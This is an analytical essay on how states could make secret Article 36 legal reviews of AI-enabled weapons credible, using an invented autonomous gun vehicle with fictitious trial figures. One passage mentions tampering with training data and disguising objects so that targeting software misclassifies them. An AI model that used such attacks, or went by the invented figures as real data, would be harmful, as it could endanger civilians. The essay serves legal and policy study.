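# How states can make secret legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons credible to outsiders

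## What a legal review of a weapon decides, and why its findings stay secret

International humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, limits which weapons armed forces may use and how they may use them. It bans some weapons outright, such as poison and blinding lasers, and applies general rules to the rest. Governments are supposed to check a new weapon against these rules before it reaches the troops. Lawyers call this check a weapons review or an Article 36 review, after the article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, that requires it of the treaty's parties. AI-enabled weapons, in which software helps find, select or attack targets, go through the same check. States seldom publish the result, so outsiders such as parliaments, allies, rivals and humanitarian organisations often learn little more than that a review took place.

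### The duty and whom it binds

Article 36 applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. A state party must "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by "any other rule of international law applicable" to that state. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that published the standard commentary on the Protocol, interprets "weapon, means or method" broadly, to cover both the hardware and the way troops will use it.

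The four stages cover a weapon's whole path into service. McClelland (2003), a British Army lawyer who reviewed land equipment, described that path in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*. A project passes through concept, assessment, demonstration and manufacture, and McClelland wanted written legal advice at each key decision, because managers may not properly weigh advice that arrives at other times. A government that buys a finished weapon abroad also needs its own review. It cannot rely on the seller's opinion or another state's, as Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006) insist in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, the ICRC's handbook for governments. "New" means new to the state in question. Modifying a weapon already in service can also make it new, though McClelland would not count an upgrade that only makes it lighter.

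More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than twenty countries were known to conduct legal reviews of weapons.

The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but both review weapons anyway. The United States was one of six delegations that proposed a provision similar to Article 36 at a 1972 conference of experts, and it set up a formal review procedure in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. Yet it treats its reviews as a matter of policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law", meaning the unwritten law that binds states even if they have not signed a treaty. Israel calls reviews "the best instrument" for keeping unlawful weapons out of its forces, but also notes that Article 36 does not bind it. On their own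 view of the law, both governments could narrow or drop their reviews without breaching a duty to review.

Common Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions, which the United States and Israel have both joined, offers another basis for a duty to review. It obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions. Goussac and Liivoja, in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (July 2026), argue that a state which fields a military AI system without checking whether it can be used lawfully has skipped a reasonable step towards preventing violations. Buchan agrees that Common Article 1 requires a review before fielding, but warns against treating this duty as identical to the one in Article 36. Article 36 applies from the study stage and covers every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights law, whereas Common Article 1 concerns humanitarian law and, on Buchan's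 reading, applies only just before adoption. Goussac and Liivoja see an advantage in the wording of Common Article 1, which is not limited to "new weapons" or to the time before first use and so suits software that keeps changing after it enters service. The argument seems sound, but neither the United States nor Israel has conceded an obligation to review, and the argument provides no procedure for asking either state how a review went.

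### Three possible answers

The reviewing authority (the official, office or committee that carries out the review) first looks for a rule that bans or restricts this kind of weapon. If it finds none, it turns to the general rules. These forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, weapons that troops cannot aim at a specific military objective, and weapons likely to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. For cases that no existing rule covers, Lawand and colleagues add a last check against "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience" (the Martens clause). Buchan thinks state practice supports a weaker reading, under which the clause only helps to interpret other rules. The disagreement matters for AI-enabled weapons because the objection that a machine should not decide whom to kill would fit most naturally under this clause.

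A legal review assesses a weapon's normal or expected use. The reviewer does not have to imagine every possible misuse, since almost any weapon can be misused.

A review can reach three conclusions. If the weapon is lawful, the project goes ahead. If it is unlawful in all circumstances, Lawand and colleagues hold that development or purchase should stop as a matter of law. The third possibility is that the weapon is lawful under conditions of use, meaning that troops may use it only within set limits on terrain, target type or human supervision. The phrase "in some or all circumstances" allows for this conditional approval. The ICRC's factsheet *Legal Review of New Weapons* (2021) also lists sending the weapon back for modification.

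The force of a review's conclusion varies by country. McClelland refers throughout to "legal advice", but notes that in some countries the reviewer has an effective veto. Lawand and colleagues and McClelland also disagree about where to put the conditions a review sets on a weapon's use. Lawand and colleagues want them in the rules of engagement or the operating procedures. McClelland keeps rules of engagement out of the review because they belong to a particular operation, which no reviewer can foresee. Under either view, soldiers have to receive the conditions through a document other than the review, so an outsider who learned that a weapon had passed would still not know whether its users had received them.

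### Bramble: an invented review

A fictional weapon called Bramble illustrates how reviewers use trial results to reach a legal conclusion. Bramble is an uncrewed ground vehicle with a machine gun, daylight and thermal cameras, and software that identifies armed attackers and fires on them without waiting for a human order. It expands on an example in Buchan of a gun-carrying vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The army that wants Bramble plans to station it on the approaches to remote bases. All figures below are fictitious.

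The review file opens with a technical description of the gun, ammunition, sensors, software version and types of target. A statement of intended use then covers where Bramble will operate, against whom and under whose supervision. The next part contains a summary of the images on which the developer trained the software, the trial plan, the trial results, and opinions from engineers and a military doctor. The file ends with the legal opinion and any conditions of use.

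The reviewer, a military lawyer, notices in the training summary that hardly any images show soldiers surrendering, whom the law forbids attacking. Lawand and colleagues say a reviewing authority should have the power to order extra tests, and this one orders them. Version 1 of the software fails to recognise a surrender in 11 of 40 staged attempts. The developer retrains it, and version 2 fails once in 200. Because retraining can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways, the trial team also repeats the earlier trials on version 2. Role-players dressed as civilians come into view, and the team counts how often Bramble marks one of them as a target.

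| Trial conditions | Civilians shown | Marked as targets | Reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 km/h, firm ground, clear daylight | 1,000 | 2 (0.2%) | Use permitted |
| 30 km/h, broken ground, heavy rain | 500 | 45 (9%) | Gun stays locked |
| Up to 10 km/h, firm ground, clear night | 60 | 0 | Gun stays locked until further trials |

The night trial has the best score but the weakest evidence behind it. If Bramble's true error rate at night were 4.9 per cent, it would still complete 60 trials without a mistake about one time in twenty (0.951^60 ≈ 0.05). So 60 trials without a mistake cannot rule out an error rate of nearly 5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

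No specific ban covers a machine gun with ordinary ammunition, and states are still considering whether autonomous weapons need a treaty of their own. Bramble's bullets wound as other bullets do, so they raise no new issue under the rule on unnecessary suffering. The rule against weapons that troops cannot direct at a specific military objective is harder to apply. The reviewer concludes that Bramble can satisfy it at walking pace in daylight but not at speed in the rain. The Protocol sets no acceptable error rate, so to decide whether a weapon with a 0.2 per cent error rate is lawful, the reviewer must judge how many civilians are likely to be nearby, how well a human sentry would do in the same place, and what else could prevent a mistake from killing someone.

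The reviewer finds Bramble "lawful under conditions of use". It may operate at up to 10 km/h, on firm ground, in clear daylight, and at least a kilometre from inhabited buildings. An operator must watch the live picture and be able to stop the gun, which locks itself if the radio link drops. The approval covers only version 2 of the software. Commanders receive these limits as a checklist, as Buchan recommends for the vehicle in the original example. If every trial had gone like the one in the rain, the reviewer would have had to reject Bramble or send it back.

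### What AI changes

With an artillery shell, the commander who picks the target settles most questions about who may lawfully be attacked. Bramble makes part of that choice itself, so its reviewer has to consider rules that used to apply mainly on the battlefield, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and assess how the software will behave in situations that have not happened yet. Goussac and Liivoja add that, depending on its use, an AI system may also engage human rights law or the law on when a state may use force at all. They argue that the lawfulness of many such systems depends less on design than on the circumstances of use, so a sound review has to identify those circumstances as well as decide whether the weapon is permitted or prohibited. An announcement that said only that Bramble is lawful would therefore omit most of what its reviewer decided.

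Some of this software does not control a weapon. Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has used in Gaza, suggest people and buildings to attack, and human officers make the final decision. Buchan counts both as "means of warfare" that need a review because they feed directly into targeting. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so whether it would review such software may depend on what a lawyer counts as part of the system.

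Trial results for AI software also carry over poorly from one setting to another. A shell that scatters within 20 metres on one range will do much the same on the next, but software trained on one landscape can fail in another. Goussac and Liivoja add that tampering with its training data could make it misclassify targets in ways that normal tests would not reveal. An enemy can also alter an object's appearance so that the software mistakes a school bus for a military transport. Buchan's more basic worry is that developers often cannot explain why a neural network gets the right answer, so a good record "may be more luck than judgement".

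Suppose Bramble's developer then sends out an update, version 3, whose only purpose is to save battery power. Under McClelland's test for hardware, an upgrade that does not change a weapon's capability does not make the weapon new. For AI, Buchan similarly requires a fresh review only after a material change, and rejects the continuous review that Australia and some scholars favour. But it can be hard to know whether a change is material. Although an engineer can see that a lighter wheel leaves a gun as it was, if version 3 involved any retraining, nobody can tell whether it still recognises a surrender without running the trials again. Buchan's rule therefore works only if somebody tests every update first, and that testing is already a good part of the review.

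Finally, much of the evidence belongs to companies. The state has the legal duty to review the weapon, but the developer has the training data, the test tools and often the only people who understand them. Goussac and Liivoja write that trade secrets, fear of liability, classification rules and reviewers' lack of technical skill can keep information even from the state. The reviewer of Bramble could order a surrender trial only because the developer had handed over an honest summary of its training images.

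### No rule requires publication

Article 36 does not mention publication. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which Lawand and colleagues quote, says the article implies a duty to set up "internal procedures" for settling the question of legality, and adds that other parties "can ask to be informed on this point". Lawand and colleagues take "this point" to mean the procedures, rather than the legality of a given weapon. They tie it to Article 84, under which parties must send one another the laws and regulations they adopt to apply the Protocol. A party must therefore tell the other parties how it reviews weapons. The guide explicitly says that a state has no obligation to make its findings public or share them with other states, and that each government decides who may see its records.

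The negotiators of the 1970s considered more intrusive options. *The Shadowy Existence of the Weapons Review and Its Impact on Disarmament* (Dienelt, 2018) describes one proposal for a committee of thirty-one states that would have considered bans and restrictions on particular weapons, and another for an independent institution to collect facts about weapons. Opponents replied that such bodies could imply disarmament, which was outside the conference's remit, and the negotiators settled on a duty that each state carries out domestically. Dienelt classes it as an obligation of conduct, meaning that a state must make the determination but Article 36 prescribes no particular conclusions, which makes compliance hard to assess. A state could truthfully report that it had made a determination about Bramble even if its review was careless.

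The law does not require secrecy either. Lawand and colleagues give reasons for opening the records, including the value of sharing experience with other states. They found that freedom-of-information laws in at least four countries covered review decisions, with exceptions for national security. In 2006 most American review reports were unclassified, and the public could request them.

### Why the file stays closed

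Buchan gives only one reason for the secrecy, "legitimate national security concerns". That reason is surely right for parts of a file like Bramble's, but such a file holds several kinds of secrets, and they are not all kept to protect the same thing.

The most obvious reason for secrecy is that the findings could expose military weaknesses. An enemy who read the table above would attack at night or in heavy rain, when the gun is locked, and one who read the 1-kilometre rule would approach through a village. Conditions of use are especially sensitive because a complete list of them also shows when and where the weapon is useless. Details of the software could show an attacker how to disguise a vehicle so that Bramble ignores it, or how to make a harmless one look hostile.

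Secrecy also protects intelligence sources. Software needs pictures or recordings of an enemy's equipment to recognise it, and some of those may come from an agent, an intercepted signal or an ally who shared them in confidence. Publishing them could expose the source even if it revealed no weakness in Bramble.

A review may also be kept secret under legal privilege, the rule in many legal systems that keeps a lawyer's advice to a client confidential. McClelland regularly calls the review "legal advice", which shows how easily the privilege could apply. The usual argument for it is that a lawyer who expects to be quoted in parliament may write less frankly, and a project manager may stop asking awkward questions. That argument has some merit, but it concerns how well a ministry runs rather than the safety of soldiers, who are in no more danger if an enemy reads a paragraph on proportionality.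 The client, here the government, can normally waive the privilege.

Commercial secrets belong to the developer. If Bramble's maker supplied its training methods in confidence, the ministry may have promised not to pass them on, and breaking that promise could make the next supplier share less. This secrecy directly protects the company's position against its competitors. It protects security only where disclosing the same details would help an enemy or deprive the state's own reviewers of evidence they need.

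The last motive for secrecy is to avoid litigation and embarrassment. If Bramble kills a farmer, the family's lawyers will want the page on which a reviewer accepted 2 errors in 1,000, and journalists will want any memo in which an engineer asked for more night trials. Governments have little reason to offer this motive as grounds for secrecy. It is the one that most clearly serves the institution's own interests, and the hardest for an outsider to rule out.

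Protecting intelligence sources and hiding a weapon's vulnerabilities are security reasons for secrecy. Privilege and the fear of lawsuits or embarrassment protect the institution, and commercial secrecy mostly protects a supplier. A rough test for a security reason is whether an adversary who read the page would fight differently or find a source. The test separates motives better than documents, because there can be both security and institutional reasons to withhold the same fact. An enemy could use Bramble's 9 per cent error rate in the rain to decide when to attack, and a court could use it to establish what the ministry knew. If a minister withholds the figure on security grounds, outsiders cannot tell from the classification stamp whether that is the true reason or only the respectable one.

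## What would make a secret review believable

A government that keeps a weapons review secret usually still wants outsiders to believe that the review was rigorous. "Rigorous" is hard to check because a review can be careful in one respect and careless in another. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, faced a similar difficulty with AI companies that promise to behave responsibly. They recommended "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. The claim that a review was rigorous can be split into five of these:

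1. A review took place before the forces fielded the weapon.
2. Competent people who were free to say no carried it out.
3. The technical evidence was adequate.
4. The reviewers applied the right legal standard.
5. The conditions of use bind the forces.

An outsider who is 90 per cent sure of each of the five claims, and treats them as independent, should be only about 59 per cent sure that all of them are true (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59).

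### Evidence for each claim

A dated record would show that the review came before fielding, and the date would reveal almost nothing useful to an enemy. For software, the record also needs a version number, because a review of version 2 of Bramble, the hypothetical gun vehicle, is no evidence that anyone reviewed version 3.

Outsiders can judge reviewers' competence by their qualifications, and their independence by their place in the chain of command. A reviewer is less independent, for example, if the general who wants the weapon also decides the reviewer's promotion. Auditors have had the same problem. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the economics of certifiers, note that the Enron scandal cast doubt on firms that audited a company's accounts while selling it consulting services. The American regulator then banned accountants from doing both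 for the same client. Financial analysts, however, publish opinions on share offerings in which their own employers are involved, and Dranove and Jin suggest that this can last if an analyst builds a personal reputation for accuracy. A military lawyer whose opinions are all secret cannot build such a reputation outside the ministry.

The ICRC expects a review to examine "all relevant empirical information" about the weapon, but how much technical evidence is enough depends on the case. An outsider told only that Bramble had "passed its night trials" would not know that there were too few trials to unlock the gun. To judge whether the evidence was adequate, outsiders need either some of the numbers or an assurance from someone who has seen them.

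The legal standard is easier to disclose, since a government can publish the rules it applies without describing any weapon. But the campaign group Article 36 (2016) points out that reviews have no established international standards, so two honest reviewers could apply different tests to the same weapon. Published rules also leave out the judgement needed to apply them, such as whether an error rate of 0.2 per cent is tolerable near a village.

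Approving a weapon with conditions on its use achieves little if the troops aren't held to them. Orders, training records and Bramble's automatic gun lock would all be evidence that the conditions bind the troops, and they must keep doing so for as long as the weapon is in service. Outsiders can compare a condition with what the forces later do only if it is public, so the forces can break a secret one without any outsider noticing.

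### Who needs convincing

The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) states that reviews should assure "commanders, soldiers, politicians, the UK public and our allies" that British weapons are lawful, but does not include rival states in that list.

These audiences need different things. Members of parliament vote on budgets and question ministers, so they mainly need to know that reviews happen on time and that reviewers can refuse to approve a weapon. A court that investigates a death will want the technical evidence and the legal reasoning. An ally whose troops serve beside Bramble cares most about the limits on its use, and an ally that wants to buy it also needs trial data for its own review. Humanitarian organisations care about the legal standard and about whether soldiers are told the limits, because civilians depend on both. Most of the public will rely on what these other groups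 conclude.

A rival state expects to face the weapon, and its soldiers may try to surrender to it, so that state has the most reason to ask whether the testing was adequate and whether the limits will hold in a war. But the evidence on those two points is also the most useful to an attacker.

A rival also has fewer ways to check what a government says about its reviews. Parliament can summon officials and punish a minister who misleads it. Allies train together and can withdraw cooperation. A rival has no such leverage, and knows that the government could gain by deceiving it. Goussac and Liivoja argue that, with no international verification regime for military AI, national reviews are the main way for states to demonstrate that their systems can be used lawfully. They think some openness about process is enough for reviews to build confidence. That is plausible for a parliament or an ally,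 but a rival would have to take the description of the process on trust too.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose an outsider learns only that the reviewing authority approved a weapon. Call a case sound if the forces really can use the weapon lawfully under the conditions set. Let *p* be the outsider's belief, before hearing the decision, that the case is sound. The authority approves sound cases at rate *a* and unsound ones at rate *b*. Bayes' rule gives the outsider's belief after an approval:

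*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are sound and get approval. The denominator is the share of all cases that get approval. With *p* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.95, the result depends on how often the authority lets unsound cases through:

| Approval rate for unsound cases (*b*) | Calculation | Belief after an approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.475) | 50% |
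| 0.4 | 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.200) | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.050) | 90% |

When *b* is 0.95, an unsound weapon is as likely to pass as a sound one, so approval is no evidence that the weapon is sound. An approval is informative only if the authority is more likely to refuse an unsound weapon than a sound one. An authority that refused one case in twenty at random could point to some refusals, but its approvals would still provide no evidence of soundness.

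The same formula helps explain why a rival needs stronger evidence. After an approval by the strict authority (*b* = 0.1), a friendly parliament's confidence rises from 80 to 97 per cent, but a suspicious rival's rises only from 10 to 51 per cent. To bring that rival to 90 per cent, the authority would have to pass no more than about 1 in 100 unsound cases.

Outsiders do not know *b*, the probability that the authority approves an unsound weapon. The ministry may not know it either, because it would have to find out which of its approved weapons were unsound. An outsider who thinks the authority is equally likely to be strict (*b* = 0.1) or a rubber stamp (*b* = 0.95) should use the average, 0.525. An approval then raises the outsider's confidence that a weapon is sound from 50 per cent to only 64 per cent. Good evidence that reviewers can and do reject weapons would therefore make every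 approval more convincing, and it need not reveal anything about a particular weapon.

### Why a low refusal rate is ambiguous

The obvious evidence, the share of weapons that the authority refuses, is hard to interpret when it is low. The authority may be approving everything, or bad designs may never reach it.

Suppose two ministries each have 100 projects, half of them unsound. In the first, lawyers advise from the start and managers drop 45 of the unsound projects. The authority approves the remaining 55, of which 50 (91 per cent) are sound. In the second, nobody consults a lawyer until the end, and the authority approves all 100, of which half are sound. Both ministries can truthfully report that they refused nothing. Bramble's formal record would be ambiguous in the same way, because it would show one approval and no refusals even though the developer retrained the software after the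 failed surrender trials.

Americans have argued over this point in the case of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on government requests for surveillance and searches. Critics called the court a rubber stamp because it approved over 99 per cent of applications. Walton (2013), then its presiding judge, replied in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee that this figure counted only final applications. It left out the many that the government had altered or withheld, often after learning that a judge would not approve them. Over three months in 2013, the court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of matters.

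Since 2015 a statute has required the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish figures on what the court granted, modified and denied. The results for 2025, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported to Congress, differ greatly depending on which applications are counted. The court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and modified eight of them. The Administrative Office instead counted proposed applications, including those for physical searches only. Of these 257 proposals, the court granted 157 unchanged, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 in full, so about 39 per cent were modified or denied at least in part.

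The fuller count is better evidence, though not conclusive. Walton conceded that it can be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone caused it. Frequent early contact also invites suspicion. KBIA (2013), a public radio station in Missouri, noted that the court's legal staff might meet the government two or three times a week, which could make the two look too close. Weapons reviewers who advise a project from the concept stage have the same problem, because they judge a design they helped to shape. A ministry that counts the changes its reviewers forced would be more convincing if it could also describe a few of them. For example, outsiders would find it much harder to dismiss a statement that the ministry had retrained software because it fired on surrendering soldiers than a statement that it had modified 30 per cent of cases.

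### When silence is bad news

Economists have worked out conditions under which outsiders should assume the worst if a ministry refuses to publish a review. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the contents but may not lie. A buyer should assume that an unlabelled box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who chooses which facts to report. The buyer treats anything missing with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

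If weapons reviews worked like this, outsiders could treat every secret review as an admission of bad findings. But the argument holds only if sellers lose little by disclosing and buyers can check what they are told. Milgrom's model assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". No outsider could verify that about Bramble. If the published results left out a night trial, outsiders couldn't tell whether the ministry had hidden a bad result or never run the trial.

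The argument also fails when a careful state has an innocent reason to stay silent. Suppose half of all reviews are sound, and states keep every unsound review secret. Suppose they also keep 90 per cent of the sound ones secret, because the findings would help an enemy. An outsider who learns that a review is secret should then put the chance that it was sound at 47 per cent, barely below the original 50. Silence is stronger evidence when the facts have little military value, such as who reviews weapons and whether the reviewers can stop a project. If states with sound reviews withheld those facts only 10 per cent of the time, and states with unsound reviews always did, silence would lower the estimate to 9 per cent. Outsiders can therefore reasonably treat silence about process as a sign of an unsound review, but should infer much less from silence about findings. Silence about process is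 weaker evidence, though, if careless states publish impressive procedures that they do not follow.

A state with a good review may also worry about setting a precedent. Dranove and Jin describe sellers who keep quiet about a good result because they fear having to publish a worse one later. Similarly, if a ministry released a favorable review of one weapon, outsiders would ask to see the next. Compulsory disclosure might not help, because it can discourage testing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish them all. Bramble's reviewer might have hesitated to order the surrender trials if any failures had to be made public.

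People also tend to be less suspicious of silence than the theory predicts. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was less favourable. The participants without that information were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Parliaments seldom get such feedback on weapons reviews, so a careless ministry may lose little by staying silent.

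Publishing only the verdict of a review might be a reasonable compromise. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's *Coarse Grades* shows that a certifier can sometimes inform the public better by publishing only "pass" or "fail", because mediocre candidates who would avoid a detailed score will then agree to be tested. States that would never publish error rates might likewise accept a one-word result. However, the model's certifier is separate from the candidate, whereas in an Article 36 review a state assesses its own weapon.

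Grossman also suggested that when buyers cannot check quality, the seller can guarantee an outcome they can see, such as a car not breaking down. A state could promise to compensate the families of civilians whom Bramble wrongly shoots. This promise would give the state a reason to be careful, but it would be weak evidence about the review, because Grossman's result requires the chance of the bad outcome to depend only on the product's quality. Civilian deaths also depend on the commander, the enemy and the terrain.

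### When openness helps an enemy

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit their weapons when both sides would save money by doing so. In their model, one state could arm secretly and another wants to be sure that it does not. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. If no level of openness meets both conditions, no agreement is possible, even though both states would prefer one. If inspections reveal nothing of military value beyond whether the state is complying, some agreement is always possible, even with imperfect monitoring.

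Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of the problem, and of how badly outsiders can misread secrecy. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The office responsible for concealing those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the failure to settle whether Iraq had such weapons contributed to the 2003 war. Britain also had a reason to resist inspections in the early 1930s, because the Admiralty feared they would show that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level".

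The severity of the conflict depends on which other secrets are "colocated", as Coe and Vaynman put it, with what inspectors need to see. In a weapons review, the secret and the evidence can be the same fact. Bramble's error rate in heavy rain is good evidence that the trials were demanding, but it would also help an enemy choose when to attack. The conflict is therefore most severe over the technical evidence and the conditions of use, and mild over the date of the review, the reviewers' powers and the legal standard. AI makes it worse because software is hard to monitor from outside. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons because ships are large and distinctive. A Bramble with unapproved software, by contrast, looks just like one with the approved version.

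The comparison with arms control has limits. In an arms treaty each state gets something in return for opening up, but Article 36 offers no reward for convincing a rival, so a state may refuse even when openness would do it little harm. A rival can also tolerate more doubt about a legal review than about a limit on missiles, because it will prepare to face the weapon whether or not it is lawful. Finally, the inspector in the model is a potential attacker, whereas the main danger in showing a file to a parliamentary committee is that the contents leak.

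States can also be wrong about how much secrecy they need. In early 1980s talks on banning intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept them at its own sensitive sites. The two sides agreed only after negotiators designed narrower inspections that still made cheating risky enough. Meanwhile, the Soviet leadership had concluded that its military was resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country's strength. They could tell because they had authority over the military and access to its secrets, which outsiders who suspect a defence ministry of similar motives lack.

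## What states have published about how they review weapons

Most states have published nothing about how they review weapons, and many may have no procedure to describe. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than twenty states review their weapons. Even if all of them are parties to Additional Protocol I, they make up less than one in eight of its more than 170 parties. The estimate leaves out any state that reviews its weapons without telling anyone.

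A state that publishes nothing about how it reviews weapons may have no process to describe, although such silence is usually a bad sign. A small army that buys a few hundred foreign rifles may never have set up a reviewing authority. Such an army isn't hiding a bad procedure, though it has breached Article 36 if it skipped the review.

The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) summarises nine states' replies to a questionnaire sent to defence officials on behalf of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The states were the United States, New Zealand, Britain, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The compendium records what these governments were willing to say about themselves in 2017 and is not an audit of their reviews. Some of the replies were unflattering, which makes them easier to believe. Switzerland admitted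 that it had not reviewed weapons systematically before 2007, and New Zealand that it had kept an internal record of its reviews only in the previous decade.

### Five procedures compared

The table compares four of those states with Australia, which was not in the compendium. The Swedish and Belgian entries date from 2017. The British entry also draws on the government's own 2016 account. The Australian entry draws on the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) and on the department's evidence to a parliamentary subcommittee, reported in the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*.

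| State | Who reviews | Who supplies the evidence | Can reviewers stop a purchase? | What triggers a new review | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | The 2026 policy names no office | Not set out; the policy requires testing | Not stated; the department promises not to deploy a weapon it cannot use lawfully | A material modification | AI policy, evidence to parliament |
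| United Kingdom | Military lawyers at a defence think tank | Procurement team, manufacturer, government scientists | Not stated; reviewers give legal advice | Any change in use or capability | 2016 account, part of the AI directive |
| United States | Authorised lawyers in each service | Developers, engineers, safety officers, test agencies | The purchase must wait until it meets the legal requirements | Depends on the extent of the change | Directives, service regulations, law-of-war manual |
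| Sweden | Independent delegation chosen by the government | The agency that wants the weapon | No, but they can advise changes | A planned modification | Ordinance, unclassified decisions on request |
| Belgium | Six-member commission in the ministry | Project manager and manufacturer | No, but the chief of defence usually follows their advice | New information that could change the advice | Little; officials see files only if they need to |

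Of the five states, Sweden has the most independent reviewers on paper. Its delegation is formally a separate authority and reports to the government once a year. But the delegation's weapons engineers come from the Defence Materiel Administration and the Defence Research Agency, which must both submit their own projects to it for review. Britain's reviewers work outside the chains of command of the navy, army and air force, and serve standard three-year tours. The 2016 account doesn't identify who decides their next posting. If that person also wants the weapon, the reviewers could feel pressure to approve it.

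Reviewers' independence does not always match their power. Sweden's delegation can only advise. In the Netherlands, the minister's decision on a review binds all the armed forces, but the chief of defence, who leads the forces that want the weapon, chairs the commission that advises the minister. New Zealand's director of defence legal services has the clearest veto in the compendium. No weapon may enter service without the director's approval, and the procedure includes no appeal. But the director's authority comes from orders of the chief of defence force, so the check is still internal.

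A formal veto may matter less than how often a reviewing authority's advice is followed. Belgium told Boulanin and Verbruggen that its commission's advice is usually followed, and Norway said that its committee's findings carry significant weight, but neither gave figures. The Netherlands came closest, replying that it had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions or restrictions. That is decent evidence that the Dutch commission does more than approve whatever it receives, although some of the conditions may have been trivial. Dutch officials also warn a service early if the decision will be negative, so that it can withdraw the request or propose another weapon. A count of formal refusals would miss those cases.

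### Whose evidence, and which tests

In Britain, the United States, Sweden and Belgium, the reviewers depend heavily on people who want the weapon approved. British procurement teams must give the reviewer all relevant documents, including trial results and computer modelling. The reviewer lists them in footnotes to the legal advice, so anyone with access to the file can trace a conclusion to its evidence. The reviewer then sends the draft to the procurement team to check the technical description. This should catch mistakes, but it also gives the team a chance to argue for approval. A second lawyer must sign the final advice, which offers some protection against the team's influence.

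Belgium's commission can run its own tests. The country's military academy has fired non-lethal projectiles at stand-ins for the human body, and the commission used such studies to recommend safety distances. The Dutch commission can ask an outside research institute for tests, and at a minimum it checks the manufacturer's data against open sources. These methods suit ammunition, but the compendium describes nothing comparable for machine-learned software, such as inspecting training data or repeating earlier trials after retraining.

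The nine states also ask different questions in their legal reviews. The Netherlands told Boulanin and Verbruggen that it does not usually treat a weapon's reliability as part of the legal review, because procurement staff assess it separately. Germany's reviewers routinely receive a statement on reliability. The difference is mostly administrative when the concern is a rifle jamming. But the reliability of Bramble, the invented gun vehicle, includes how often its software mistakes a civilian for an attacker, and the Dutch approach could leave that error rate out of the legal review.

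The United States takes a narrower view of targeting. Its Department of Defense told Boulanin and Verbruggen that targeting issues generally do not determine whether a weapon is lawful, because that may depend on the facts of a particular operation. This position is less reasonable if the weapon itself helps choose the target. American reviewers do reject inherently indiscriminate weapons, so a bad enough Bramble would still fail review. A Bramble that worked in daylight but not in rain might pass, and someone else would have to limit its use, because an American reviewer acting alone generally cannot attach conditions.

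Britain's rule on updates looks stricter than America's. Britain promises a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability, while in America a new review "may be warranted", depending on the extent of the modification. Under either rule, version 3 of Bramble's software, the battery-saving update, could go unreviewed if its developer wrongly reported no change in capability. Belgium's rule lets the commission reopen a case when new information emerges, which would help if someone found the fault later, perhaps after an accident.

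### Newer policies on military AI

Since 2012, the US Department of Defense has required some autonomous weapons to pass a policy review in addition to the legal one, under Directive 3000.09. As Boulanin and Verbruggen described it, two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The department reissued the directive in January 2023, and The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* contrasts its requirement for senior-level review with Australia's approach. Outsiders can learn from the directive how senior the approving officials must be, but it doesn't list the weapons they have approved.

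Outsiders may also struggle to tell which weapons need the extra approval. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. If officials can define the term to exclude a particular system, outsiders can't tell from the published procedure how officials treated that system.

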